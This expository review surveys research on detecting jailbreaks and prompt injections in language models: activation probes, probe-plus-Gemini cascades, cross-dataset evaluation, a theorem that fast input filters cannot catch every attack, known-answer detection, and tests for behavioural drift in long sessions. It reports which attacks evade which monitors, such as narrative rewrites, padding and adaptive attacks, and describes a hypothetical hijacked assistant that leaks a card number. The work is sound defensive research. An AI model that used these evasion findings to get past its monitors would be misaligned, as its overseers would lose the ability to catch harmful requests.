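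Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to produce about 2,500 variants of an attention probe. AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. The researchers kept two variants, one from early in the run and one from the end. Both take a maximum over tokens, much like MultiMax. The later one missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of long harmless prompts. It was trained only on shorter prompts, but according to an appendix, AlphaEvolve used results on long prompts to help choose which designs to keep, so the later probe had an advantage over the other probes in the test.

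A probe's design affected its error more than its random starting point did. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. This selection reduced the final error by 0.8 percentage points on average, while the difference between the mean probe and the best design was about 3.9 points. The best few designs were too close to rank.

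These results come from explicit requests surrounded by code, mostly at the beginning or end of the prompt. The long test included no requests buried in novels or email archives and no many-shot prompts. A many-shot attack might be easier to detect because it contains hundreds of harmful passages. A request split up across a document could be much harder to detect because no single window would contain enough of it.

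### Comparing the probe with a language model

Kramár and colleagues report that their probes perform better than language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The saving is clear, but whether the probes are more accurate depends on how each kind of error is weighted. The paper's final measure weights the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed-attack rate and 25 times as heavily as the false positive rate on harmless security questions. By this measure, the selected probe's overall error is 2.64%, slightly worse than 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

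An earlier version of the measure counted missed attacks one-fifth as much and reversed the order, with the selected probe design scoring 0.88%, Pro 0.94% and Flash 1.32%. The researchers changed the weights because the earlier ones led to very high miss rates. A company that cares mainly about not bothering ordinary users might still prefer the probe, while one that fears a single successful attack might prefer Flash.

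The probe was weakest in a test that didn't involve long prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote short requests for help with cyberattacks as narratives containing the requests, and an automated judge checked that the replies were still harmful. The selected probe missed 42.46% of these prompts, while Flash missed 20.65%. If each attempt independently had the same chance of success, an attacker would get past the probe within three attempts 81% of the time. The probe missed only 2.41% of prompts built from publicly known jailbreaks, so a low miss rate on known attacks is weak evidence that a probe will catch new ones.

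Averaging scores over a window may account for part of the 42.46% miss rate. A probe with the same training design that used the highest single-token score instead of the highest window average missed 22.97% of these narratives. However, it raised false alarms on 12.75% of harmless security questions, compared with 6.71% for the window average.

Even this test was milder than a determined attack. Kramár and colleagues used single rewrites in the main test because giving the attacking model up to ten turns, with feedback on whether it had fooled the probe and the target, had worked no better than repeating the first turn. An attacker who studied the probe could presumably do better, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

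### Letting Gemini decide the uncertain cases

A cascade can combine the probe's low cost with the language model's better judgement of disguised requests. Anthropic's 2025 cascade let the probe clear a prompt as harmless but sent everything else to a large classifier. This cut the cost more than tenfold without much loss of accuracy. In Google's version, the probe can also make the final decision that a prompt is harmful. With a probe score $f$ and two thresholds $\tau_1 < \tau_2$, the rule is

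$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if } f \le \tau_1,\\ \text{Gemini decides} & \text{if } \tau_1 < f < \tau_2,\\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } f \ge \tau_2. \end{cases}$$

To choose the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues sort a set of labelled prompts by probe score and start with Gemini classifying all of them. They then reassign prompts to the probe from either end of the list, always choosing the end where each avoided Gemini call adds the least error. Repeating this until the probe classifies every prompt gives the best available trade-off between the number of Gemini calls and error.

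A cascade in which the probe passes some prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The error was lowest when the probe passed on about 8% of prompts, though an appendix gives this share as about 3%. The cascade can make fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone because the two make different mistakes. Flash wrongly flagged 14.09% of short harmless security questions and the probe 6.71%, so a confident score from the probe can prevent some of Flash's false alarms.

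The size of the improvement is uncertain. Most points on the cost curve have overlapping error bars, and the researchers used the test data to identify the best ones, which makes those points look slightly better than they are.

An attacker could also target the first stage, as Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned in 2025. Their own evidence came from attacks on other classifiers by people who didn't know about the probes.

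Long prompts can also weaken detection at the second stage. Martin and Roger found in *Classifier Context Rot* that leading models used as classifiers overlook dangerous actions more often in longer transcripts. In Google's test, Flash missed a smaller share of long attacks than of short ones, but Flash Lite's miss rate rose from 11.37% on short attacks to 55.41% on long ones. Flash may have avoided the decline because Google's long prompts contained a plain request, often at one end, while Martin and Roger's transcripts included subtly dangerous actions by a coding agent.

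### False alarms from isolated words

A maximum works best when the evidence is in a few tokens, and whether it is depends on what the detector is meant to find. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared methods for detecting false statements in a model's answers. On one model, the advantage of a maximum over an average grew from 8.1 to 12.1 points when the limit on answer length rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens.

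By contrast, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that taking the maximum over all tokens did worse than reading only the last token in all six of its comparisons. The last token's activations can reflect the whole text, which may suit a property such as truthfulness better than a search for one suspicious phrase. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which studied environmental, social and governance topics, found that the last token worked best for environmental content and the maximum worked best for the other two.

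A probe that judges a prompt by its highest score can wrongly flag harmless discussions of dangerous science, because they contain the same alarming words as harmful ones. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) tried to make probes less sensitive to such words. They averaged the scores of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows instead of using only the highest score. When training on harmless conversations, they also penalised scores that varied sharply between the suspicious windows.

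The rule shouldn't miss a short request in a long document, since a 50-token request contains 35 complete windows of 16 tokens. But it doesn't fully prevent isolated words from influencing the result. Because the windows overlap, one token with an extremely high score raises the scores of 16 windows, and all eight selected windows may contain it.

Still, at a false positive rate of 1%, the method caught 35.55% more attacks than strong earlier probes. On chemical weapons tests with Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 81.7% on a measure that emphasises low false positive rates, compared with 78.9% for a version of the probe from Constitutional Classifiers++ and 70.1% for a version of Google's rolling-means probe. The exchanges in these weapons tests averaged only about 3,000 tokens, so the ranking might change at 900,000 tokens. He and colleagues report that their probe still performs poorly on long, legitimate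 conversations between experts, where technical terms keep the scores high throughout.

### Harmful requests and steered models

A probe learns the distinction its training labels describe. Kramár and colleagues labelled prompts by whether they asked for help with a cyberattack, so their probe was not trained to recognise that a context is steering the model. Probes for persona or factuality need to be trained on different labels.

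Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, show what labels for steering can look like. In one of their tasks, a model has to accept or reject a proposed change to a program. The researchers run each case once normally and once with an injected instruction to accept. They keep the cases in which the model accepts after reading the injection, and label each one by whether the model had rejected the same change without it:

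$$y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } q_c \ne q^* \text{ and } q = q^*,\\ 0 & \text{if } q_c = q^* \text{ and } q = q^*. \end{cases}$$

Here $q^*$ is the answer the injection asks for, $q_c$ is the model's answer without it, and $q$ is the answer with it. Every case contains an injection, so even a perfect injection detector would flag them all and couldn't tell which injections changed the answer. A second task used the same setup, with a user's hint in a moral question in place of the injection.

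Their monitors are larger than a simple probe. Each adds trainable weights that become active only after the conversation ends, and the monitor then answers a question about what happened. Across four open models, monitors with access to the original activations reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. AUROC is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

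However, those activations added little. When Oldfield and colleagues gave the monitors the same text in a different format, which made the model compute new activations, the AUROC was still 0.95 to 0.97. The original activations helped more when rewording the prompt changed the model's behaviour. All these monitors also had access to the model's answer, whereas Google's probes score only the prompt.

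## Whether every adversarial input can be detected

A detector can do well in every published test and still miss an attack unlike any in its training data. Experiments can measure how often this happens. A theorem from 2025 shows that, for at least some models, no detector can catch every attack.

### Testing on data from a new source

Researchers often test a detector by cross-validation. They shuffle their labelled examples, divide them into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. Examples from the same dataset therefore end up in both training and testing. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this inflates the results.

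Fomin combined 18 datasets with about 105,000 examples, 47% of them malicious. They include jailbreaks, prompt injections, openly harmful requests and harmless text such as emails from Enron. Most of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text, so a detector can get the label right by recognising the source. It might learn that anything resembling a corporate email is harmless, and then miss an injection hidden in one. Fomin also trained a simple classifier to identify the source dataset from a model's activations, and it was right 89% of the time.

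Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes this advantage. The researcher trains the detector on every dataset except one, tests it on that one, and repeats this for each dataset. Fomin did this with simple activation probes that read the last token of the user's message. The table gives their AUC (also called AUROC). Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out |
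|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

On the Llama model, a harmless example scored higher than an attack in about one pair in 250 under cross-validation, and in about one in 11 when the dataset was new to the probe. Part of this increase may come from pooling the scores of many separately trained probes, because a score of 0.7 from one probe may not mean the same as 0.7 from another. But an operator has the same problem, since they have to set the threshold before the new kind of text arrives.

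The drop varied greatly between datasets. The Llama probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of Enron emails when its training data included other emails from that collection, and 17.4% when it didn't. It caught 99% of the injections in InjecAgent, which are aimed at agents, but only 43% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. The corresponding probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none of the InjecAgent injections.

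Ready-made text classifiers weren't a safe alternative. Llama Guard caught 97% of openly harmful requests but only 27% of injections hidden in outside material, with a false positive rate of 3.0%. Fomin's probe, at a similar false positive rate of 3.7%, caught 65% of the openly harmful requests and 53% of the hidden injections. A third option, asking a language model to judge each prompt, depended heavily on the wording of the question. Across four wordings, it caught between 11% and 93% of hidden injections, and the wording that caught 93% also flagged about 19% of harmless prompts.

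Fomin tried seven standard techniques for making classifiers less dependent on their training sources. The best raised overall accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. Removing the directions in activation space that best identified the dataset lowered accuracy by 1.75 points, which suggests that some of those directions also carry information about harm. It's unclear how much of the gap comes from detectors recognising sources, because disabling 14 features that Fomin had identified as shortcuts hardly changed the AUC, and a left-out dataset may contain kinds of attack that the others lack.

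### Asking the model to classify the prompt

A short instruction added after the user's message can recover some of the lost accuracy. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) instructed the model to begin its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe reads the activations at the end of this instruction. The software then discards the instruction, so it doesn't affect the reply to the user.

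The tests covered 13 benchmarks, nine of which contain attacks, and no probe was trained on the benchmark used to test it. The instruction raised average AUC by 0.038 on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.032 on Gemma-4-12B and 0.006 on Qwen3.5-9B. The Qwen probe already averaged about 0.94 without the instruction, so it had less room to improve.

Asking the model to classify the input as "A" or "B" raised AUC by 3.6 points on the Llama model and 2.7 on the Gemma model, even though neither label was explained. An irrelevant sentence about the ocean didn't help on Llama but added 1.3 points on Gemma. Asking for a classification seems to make attacks and harmless prompts easier to separate in the activations, but David and Fomin don't know why.

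The meaningless labels did much worse when false alarms had to be rare. With the threshold set for a false positive rate of 1%, the Llama probe detected an average of 31% of attacks without any instruction, 51% with the labels "malicious" and "benign", and only 22% with "A" and "B".

A detector can have a high AUC and still be useless in practice. On Mosscap, a benchmark of attempts to make a model reveal a password, the Qwen probe with the malicious/benign instruction had an AUC of 0.90, but it caught only 0.5% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. Most attacks scored higher than most harmless prompts, but a few harmless prompts scored higher than nearly all the attacks. To keep the false positive rate at 1%, the threshold had to be above most of those few harmless prompts.

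David and Fomin used only chat-style prompts, so the gains may not carry over to long documents or to the tool results that agents read. Both work at the security company Zenity, as Fomin did at the time of the earlier study. Replication by another group would make the findings more convincing.

### HERALD and its benchmark scores

Some detectors still report very high scores on data from other sources. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, presents one called HERALD. At every layer of the model, HERALD measures how closely the activations of the prompt's last token align with a learned "harm direction". This alignment tends to rise steadily across layers for harmful prompts and to stay flat or fluctuate for harmless ones. A very small neural network then classifies the prompt from seven numbers that describe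 the pattern, such as how steadily the alignment rises and the layer where it first becomes high.

The results use F1, which combines two shares. Precision $P$ is the share of flagged cases that are really harmful, and recall $R$ is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Suppose a detector catches 90 of 100 attacks and wrongly flags 10 of 100 harmless prompts. Precision, recall and F1 are all 90%. If the test had 10,000 harmless prompts and the detector flagged the same share of them, it would raise 1,000 false alarms. Precision would fall to 8% and F1 to 15%, although the detector hadn't changed. AUC would stay the same. Mohammad and Bayazıt average F1 for the harmful class with F1 for the harmless class, which softens this effect, but the average in this example would still fall from 90% to 55%.

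On the open model OLMo2-7B, HERALD averaged 89.3 over eight benchmarks. It scored 98.4 on WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks, against 96.9 for the best of four text classifiers. HERALD was trained on one collection, WildGuardMix, and seven of the eight benchmarks were other datasets, so this was not ordinary cross-validation and was closer to Fomin's test than the high scores might suggest.

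But WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak draw on the same source. Mohammad and Bayazıt checked this by selecting 412 WildJailbreak prompts that differed most from the training data. HERALD's score fell to 95.7, and its lead over the best text classifier fell from 1.5 points to 0.9. (The paper describes the remaining lead as about 2.5 to 3 points, which doesn't match its own figures.)

Changing the training data had a larger effect. When HERALD was trained only on the Aegis dataset, its score on HarmBench fell from 97.4 to 88.6 on OLMo2-7B and from 97.6 to 84.9 on Llama-3.1-8B. It still did better than the two other activation-based methods compared. Even with the original training data, it scored only 73.1 and 74.6 on two benchmarks where, the researchers suggest, much of the harm is implied or depends on context.

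Adding 200 harmless tokens to the end of jailbreak prompts lowered HERALD's score on the Llama model from 86.3 to 81.5. The drop is small, but it is the most worrying result for long contexts because a million-token window can hold 5,000 times as much padding.

### A theorem about prompts that fast filters can't detect

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study filters that read each prompt and decide whether to pass it to the model. A filter could stop every attack by blocking everything, so they require it to let harmless prompts through. They prove that, for some models, no filter much faster than the model can do this and also stop the attacks. More varied training data might make detectors better at recognising new attacks, but it couldn't make a filter that fast work for those models.

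The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is quick to create but takes a long, predictable amount of computation to solve, and using many processors at once doesn't help much. The proof uses a version that cryptographers proposed in 1996. Nobody has published a shortcut for solving it on an ordinary computer, or proved that none exists. A large quantum computer would break it. Newer puzzles might resist quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues leave open whether their theorem can use these puzzles.

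The theorem starts with any model $M$ and any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, a condition that long prompts easily meet. It establishes that there is an altered model $M'$ and a source of hostile prompts for it. On almost all the harmless prompts, $M'$ behaves exactly as $M$ does. On a hostile prompt, it behaves almost exactly as $M$ would if someone had openly given it a harmful prompt. And for every sufficiently fast filter,

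$$\big|\Pr[\text{flags a hostile prompt}] - \Pr[\text{flags a harmless prompt}]\big| \le \delta,$$

where $\delta$ can be made small by making the puzzle harder to break.

If $\delta$ is 0.01% and a filter flags 0.1% of harmless prompts, it flags at most 0.11% of hostile ones. If the developer lowered the threshold until the filter caught half the hostile prompts, the filter would also block about half the harmless ones.

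The model's own training still provides protection despite the theorem. If $M$ refuses a harmful request, $M'$ will almost always refuse the same request when it is disguised. The danger is a jailbreak that already works on $M$ but that a filter would normally catch.

### How far the theorem applies to real models

The theorem shows that a model like $M'$ exists for every $M$, but not that any model in use is like $M'$. Claude or Gemini may lack the unusual ability that $M'$ needs to act on the hostile prompts. In this respect, the result is weaker than the theorem of Wolf and colleagues, which applies to every model that meets its conditions.

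Ball and colleagues acknowledge that $M'$ may behave in a contrived way, but still conclude that filtering harmful inputs without access to a model's internals is impossible in principle. That is too strong if it means that filtering must fail for every model. The theorem rules out a fast filter that is guaranteed to work whatever model it protects. They defend their broader warning by pointing out that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. In 2016, for example, an attacker stole more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that people had regarded as theoretical. Such cases are a good reason to take the possibility of similar weaknesses in language models seriously, but we can't infer from them how likely those weaknesses are.

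The theorem matters most to a company that uses a model it didn't build and can't inspect. Since $M'$ and $M$ behave alike on almost all harmless prompts, the company couldn't tell which one it had by trying ordinary requests. Ball and colleagues also consider a model that cooperates with an attacker, for instance through a shared secret key, which somebody would probably have had to plant. In that case, even a filter with more computing time than the model can fail, and the proof needs only a weaker cryptographic assumption.

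The theorem also applies only to filters that are much faster than the model. If the model needs about $t$ steps per token, the theorem covers filters whose running time grows more slowly than $t^{\epsilon}$, for some constant $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. The paper doesn't give a value for $\epsilon$. If it were one half and $t$ were $10^{12}$, then $t^{\epsilon}$ would be a million steps. A text classifier that used 1% as much computation as the model would take $10^{10}$ steps, ten thousand times more. This comparison is rough, because the theorem describes what happens as $t$ grows and ignores constant factors. But the theorem doesn't cover a classifier that always uses a fixed percentage of the model's computation, however small that percentage is.

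Such a classifier might still miss the hostile prompts. To catch them, it would have to use its computing time on the right calculation, and training on ordinary attacks doesn't teach it to do that.

Ball and colleagues argue that a filter as powerful as the model would be pointless, because a developer could use the filter in place of the model and would also have to make sure that the filter was safe. The first reason is less convincing when the filter is an older model that the developer trusts more, because it may be too weak to do the main model's work but still good enough to check its prompts. Some operators would pay for such a filter.

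### Detectors that use more than the prompt

An exchange classifier can get around the theorem about prompts because it reads the reply together with the prompt. If the reply contains instructions for making a weapon, the classifier can stop it even if the prompt looked harmless.

Ball and colleagues prove a second theorem for filters that read both the prompt and the reply, and it holds even for filters that run longer than the model. However, the theorem constructs the standard of harm along with the model, so that no efficient filter can recognise which replies are harmful. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that filtering replies is easy when harm is easy to recognise. Their hypothetical example of a difficult case is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

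The second theorem is therefore a weak objection to classifiers that look for weapons instructions, provided the model writes them in a form the classifier can read. It's more relevant to advice whose effects appear only later. A monitor on the shopping assistant can detect a card number in an outgoing message, but it may have no way to detect that manipulation led the assistant to recommend one washing machine over another.

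The conclusion of Ball and colleagues covers only filters outside the model's internals, so it doesn't apply to probes that read the model's activations. If a model has to work out what a disguised request means before acting on it, some trace of the result should appear in those activations.

The probe would still have to detect that trace. No theorem guarantees that it can, and the leave-one-dataset-out results show that probes often miss new attacks even without cryptographic disguise. Detection also depends on when the probe reads the activations. HERALD finishes before the model begins to reply, and Mohammad and Bayazıt acknowledge that it would miss harmful intent that becomes clear only after extended reasoning. A probe that scores every token of the reply, like the one in Constitutional Classifiers++, has more chances to detect such intent.

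### The value of a detector without a guarantee

Attackers have defeated published defences with methods simpler than a time-lock puzzle. Fomin reports that Nasr and colleagues showed in October 2025 that adaptive attacks, which an attacker adjusts to a particular defence, could bypass twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Neither Zenity study tested adaptive attacks, and Fomin warns that a detector that does well on new datasets may still be vulnerable to them.

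Still, a detector can be useful without catching everything, because failed attempts can have consequences for the attacker. Suppose a service closes an account after three flagged prompts, and each attack independently has a 10% chance of getting past the detector. An attacker has a 27% chance of succeeding before losing the account, and needs about four accounts on average. If the detector missed only 1% of attacks, the chance would be 3% and the attacker would need about 34 accounts. Needing that many accounts might deter a casual attacker but not a well-funded one. These figures also overstate the protection if the attacker can reuse the first prompt that works.

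How long a successful prompt keeps working depends on how quickly the developer can update the detector. On one dataset of prompt injections, Fomin's Llama probe was right 69.1% of the time without training on that dataset and 94.5% after training on other examples from it. The two figures come from different samples, and part of the gain may come from the probe recognising the dataset. Even so, collecting examples of a new attack and retraining could plausibly recover much of the lost accuracy.

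A simple probe may not need many training examples. With 100 per class, HERALD scored 83.7 on WildGuardMix using OLMo2-7B, compared with 87.9 for the full training set. Mohammad and Bayazıt argue that HERALD's small size makes frequent updates practical, and that it's harder to evade than a detector with a single score because an attacker has to fool several measurements at once. They tested neither claim against someone trying to evade it. They also plan to publish the harm directions, and accept that someone might be able to use them to design prompts that HERALD misses. That attacker could practise on a private copy without losing any accounts.

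An update also requires the developer to learn that an attack has succeeded. A customer whose card number was stolen will probably complain, but someone who has obtained instructions for a weapon won't. Developers have to find the second kind of failure themselves or pay other people to report it.

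## Testing a running model with fixed questions

An attack that gets past every filter may still show up in the model's later behaviour. An operator can check for this by asking the running model and a fresh one the same test questions and comparing their answers.

### Copying the conversation

The operator copies the conversation at some point, say after the fiftieth message. The software adds a test question to the copy, records the model's answer and deletes the copy. The live conversation continues unaffected. This is easy because running the same model on the same fifty messages recreates the model's state at that point.

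The operator can ask each question in a separate copy of the conversation, so 25 questions can start from the same point without any answer influencing another, and a user who is trying to steer the model never sees the questions. A question asked in the live conversation would become part of the context and could change what the model does next, including how it answers later test questions. For example, a model that has just declined to name a favourite programming language will probably decline again at the next check, because its earlier answer is still in the context.

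The questions have to cover the behaviour that worries the operator, because a shift in one area may not appear in another. A shopping assistant that has come to favour one supplier may still refuse every request about weapons. The set also needs control questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", whose answers shouldn't depend on the conversation. If the copy gets those wrong too, the cause is more likely to be a software fault or an overlong context than steering.

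### How many answers are enough

Language models choose their words partly at random, so one unusual answer proves little. Suppose the test question asks whether to buy from a certain shop straight away. A fresh model recommends comparing prices first in 90% of its answers, and the copy does so in 70%. With $n$ answers from each, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

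The standard error of the difference is 24 percentage points with five answers each, more than the 20-point difference. With 25 answers each, it is 11 points, so the difference is 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. With 60 answers each, the test would detect a shift of this size about 80% of the time.

More comparisons also produce more false alarms. At that threshold, asking 25 questions at 12 points in a conversation would produce about 15 apparent shifts by chance, so an operator who runs many tests needs a stricter threshold.

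The answers also cost money. In one *ContextEcho* experiment, generating and scoring 300 answers from Claude Sonnet 5 cost $17.58, or about six cents each. At that price, 60 answers to one question would cost about $3.50. A company might pay this to check an agent that has worked all day with access to customer records, but it is unlikely to pay this for every chat.

### What happened in long coding sessions

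*ContextEcho* applied the method to 57 sessions that 29 people had donated from Claude Code and Codex CLI, OpenAI's equivalent. For the main comparison, the researchers took one session of 9,643 steps, copied it at 12 points and tested 23 models from ten organisations.

They wrote 25 questions, including "Who are you?" and "What do you think of me?", but based their main results on five about coding, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer from 0 to 3 without knowing which context had produced it. An answer that began by denying any personal preferences could score 3, while one that simply chose Python and praised it scored 0. The baseline was the same model after meaningless filler with the same length and turn structure as the real text. The drift gap is the average difference between the two scores:

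$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(J_q^{\text{filler}} - J_q^{\text{session}}\right),$$

where $Q$ is the set of questions and $J_q$ is the score for question $q$. A positive gap means that the session made the answers less like those of the trained assistant. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Score after filler | Score after the session | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
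| Nemotron Super 120B | 2.53 | 1.70 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.73 | 1.35 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |

The gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of the 23 models. On five factual control questions, it was zero for 21 of the 22 models tested. A preference for Python is harmless, so these scores measure a change in manner, not a loss of safety.

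Opus 4.1 expressed preferences freely even after filler, which left little room for a larger gap. Its tiny gap therefore doesn't mean that it kept to the assistant's manner. A comparison with a baseline detects only change, so it misses any fault that the baseline shares.

"Drift" is a slightly misleading word because, across the 57 sessions, the gap was already present at the first check and shrank slightly later. Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 at the first step, while Sonnet 4.6 developed one between the fifth and twenty-fifth steps. Shuffled text from the same session and text from an unrelated session had about the same effect, so the cause seems to be reading real agent work in general. All 23 models were reading a transcript that Claude had written, so how far they would drift in their own sessions is unknown.

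Compressing the context didn't remove the shift. The software replaced older messages with a summary 169 times in the 57 sessions. The gap changed by an average of −0.03 (95% interval −0.07 to +0.02). If almost any real session text can shift a model within a few steps, a summary followed by more of the same work is unlikely to undo the shift.

The measured size of the effect depends on the judge. Over the 57 sessions, Sonnet 5 had an average gap of 0.17 when Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers. Across five judges, the average ranged from −0.12 to 0.17, and the combined scores of the Claude and GPT judges gave a gap indistinguishable from zero. The judges agreed more closely on which models drifted most. In September 2026, with Sonnet 4.6 as judge, the researchers measured gaps of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6 Astra.

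Some early results also disappeared when the researchers collected more answers. Haiku 4.5 seemed to have a gap of 0.60 at the first step with five answers per condition, but with 25 the gap was 0.24 and could have been due to chance. DeepSeek V3's gap at one late point went from −1.00 to about +0.5 in a larger rerun, although empty replies from the model's hosting company had contributed to the first figure.

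### What reminders did

The researchers also tried to reverse the shift by inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens before the test question. It reminded the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and gave an example of a terse reply. In ten sessions with Sonnet 5, the average score rose from 1.54 to 2.91. Stating the same instructions both before and after the session text raised it to 2.99. Exchanges in the same format on unrelated topics, such as unit conversions, raised it to between 1.90 and 2.16, so part of the benefit came from any orderly interruption.

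The high scores are less impressive because the reminder contains the answers to the test. A model that has just read that it has no aesthetic preferences can easily answer correctly when asked what kind of code it finds most beautiful. A fairer test used four strict output formats that the reminder didn't mention, and a program checked the results. Sonnet 5 passed 82.1% of these tests without a reminder, 90.2% with it and 89.4% with the exchange about unit conversions. On these tasks, the reminder about identity raised the pass rate only 0.8 percentage points more than the unit conversion exchange did.

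### A task with one right answer

A normal model's answers vary, so testing it requires comparing samples. Known-answer detection avoids this comparison by using a task with exactly one right answer. It also looks for a change in behaviour, but in a separate detector model that is given the suspect text, so it tests the input rather than the running model.

The detector model receives an instruction to repeat a random string, such as "DGDSGHN", and to ignore the text that follows. The suspect text comes next. After an ordinary film review, the model repeats the string. If the review contains an injected instruction, the model may follow that instead and never write the string. With $g$ for the detector model, $s$ for the instruction, $x$ for the suspect text and $k$ for the string, the rule is

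$$\text{flag } x \quad \text{if} \quad k \notin g(s \,\|\, x),$$

where $\|$ means that one text follows the other.

The method works best with a model that resists injections poorly, since a model that always ignored them would classify every text as clean. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) found known-answer detection the most effective of the detectors then available, though it still missed some attacks. In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a detector to be more vulnerable to injections. They rewarded it for repeating the string after clean text and for failing to repeat it after injected text. Between training rounds, they generated new injections that the current version missed.

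DataSentinel raised one false alarm on 700 clean texts and missed at most 7% of attacks of any type in the main tests. Known-answer detection with an untrained model flagged up to 10% of the clean texts for some tasks and missed up to 21% of one strong type of attack. PromptGuard, a classifier from Meta, caught every attack of that type but flagged 60% to 100% of the clean texts. A DataSentinel check took about 1.6 seconds, roughly a tenth of the time the main model needed for its task.

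The sample of clean texts was small, so one false alarm in 700 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 1%. The texts were also short, mostly single sentences and text messages, so the results don't show how the detector would perform on a full context window.

A more basic limit is that the detector reacts to instructions in general. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may flag harmless ones and is less effective when the attacker's task is of the same type as the user's. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a grammar tool that returns the advice "use active voice for clarity" to a writing assistant. The paper proposes a classifier that also considers the user's task, to separate helpful instructions from conflicting ones. The supplier's pages would probably pass known-answer detection because they contain no instructions.

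The detector's reaction is also an imperfect guide to what the main model will do, because the two read the text after different instructions. Liu and colleagues found that some texts passed the check but still changed the main model's task. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) argues that known-answer detection has a structural weakness that further training can't easily fix.

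### Asking a model about its own state

The least useful questions in *ContextEcho* were those closest to asking the running model whether something had changed, such as "Who are you?" Models whose manner had changed still described themselves as usual. Across six models with clear drift, the average gap was only 0.09 on these questions, compared with 0.61 on the coding questions.

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, compared models' self-reports with their activations. Eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters each held 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. Four activation probes tracked how happy, interested, focused and impulsive the model's replies were. After every turn, the researchers asked the model to rate the same states from 0 to 9, then left the question and answer out of the conversation. They take no position on whether the models feel anything.

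Over ten turns, the average ratings for happiness, interest and focus rose while the probe scores for all three fell. Both rose only for impulsivity. Even where a rating was significantly and positively associated with the probe score from before the question, that score explained only about 2% of the variation in the rating. In the corresponding cases, the probe score from after the question, at the start of the model's answer, explained 13.6%.

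Asking the question moved the probe scores, typically by about three standard deviations compared with the scores after the user's real next message. A question about the length of the previous reply moved them just as far. Both questions asked for a single digit, so the change may partly reflect the model preparing to write a number. Deleting the copy keeps the question out of the live conversation, but the question still affects the measurement.

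When Martorell and Bianchi shifted the activations toward one of the four states, the model's rating of that state usually moved in the expected direction. But a rating was more closely related to the probe for its own state than to the probes for the other three in only 9 of 32 cases. A model's ratings of itself were also related almost as strongly to its ratings of the user as to its ratings of "the assistant".

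Larger models didn't report their earlier state any better, though the largest had 27 billion parameters and leading models are probably much bigger. The study used one wording per state, didn't let the models reason before answering, and didn't ask them whether anyone had steered them. Still, the results give an operator little reason to treat a model's report that it feels normal as evidence that it is normal.

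### Normal answers and changed actions

The main objection to test questions is that an affected model may answer them normally and still act differently on its task. For example, the hijacked shopping assistant can name the capital of France and explain why people should never share card details, then send the card number. In Geng and colleagues' persuasion experiments, stated beliefs and behaviour also changed at different times.

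Opus 4.1 is a real but mild example. Its answers to the coding questions in *ContextEcho* hardly changed. But when the researchers asked for a single terminal command with no introduction or formatting, it complied 17.5 percentage points less often after real sessions than after filler. In the main session, its typical reply was almost eight times as long.

That result also suggests that an operator could answer the objection by giving the copy a small task and checking what it does. A program can often score the outcome, which removes the disagreement between judges. The copy needs simulated tools, because otherwise a test purchase would place a real order.

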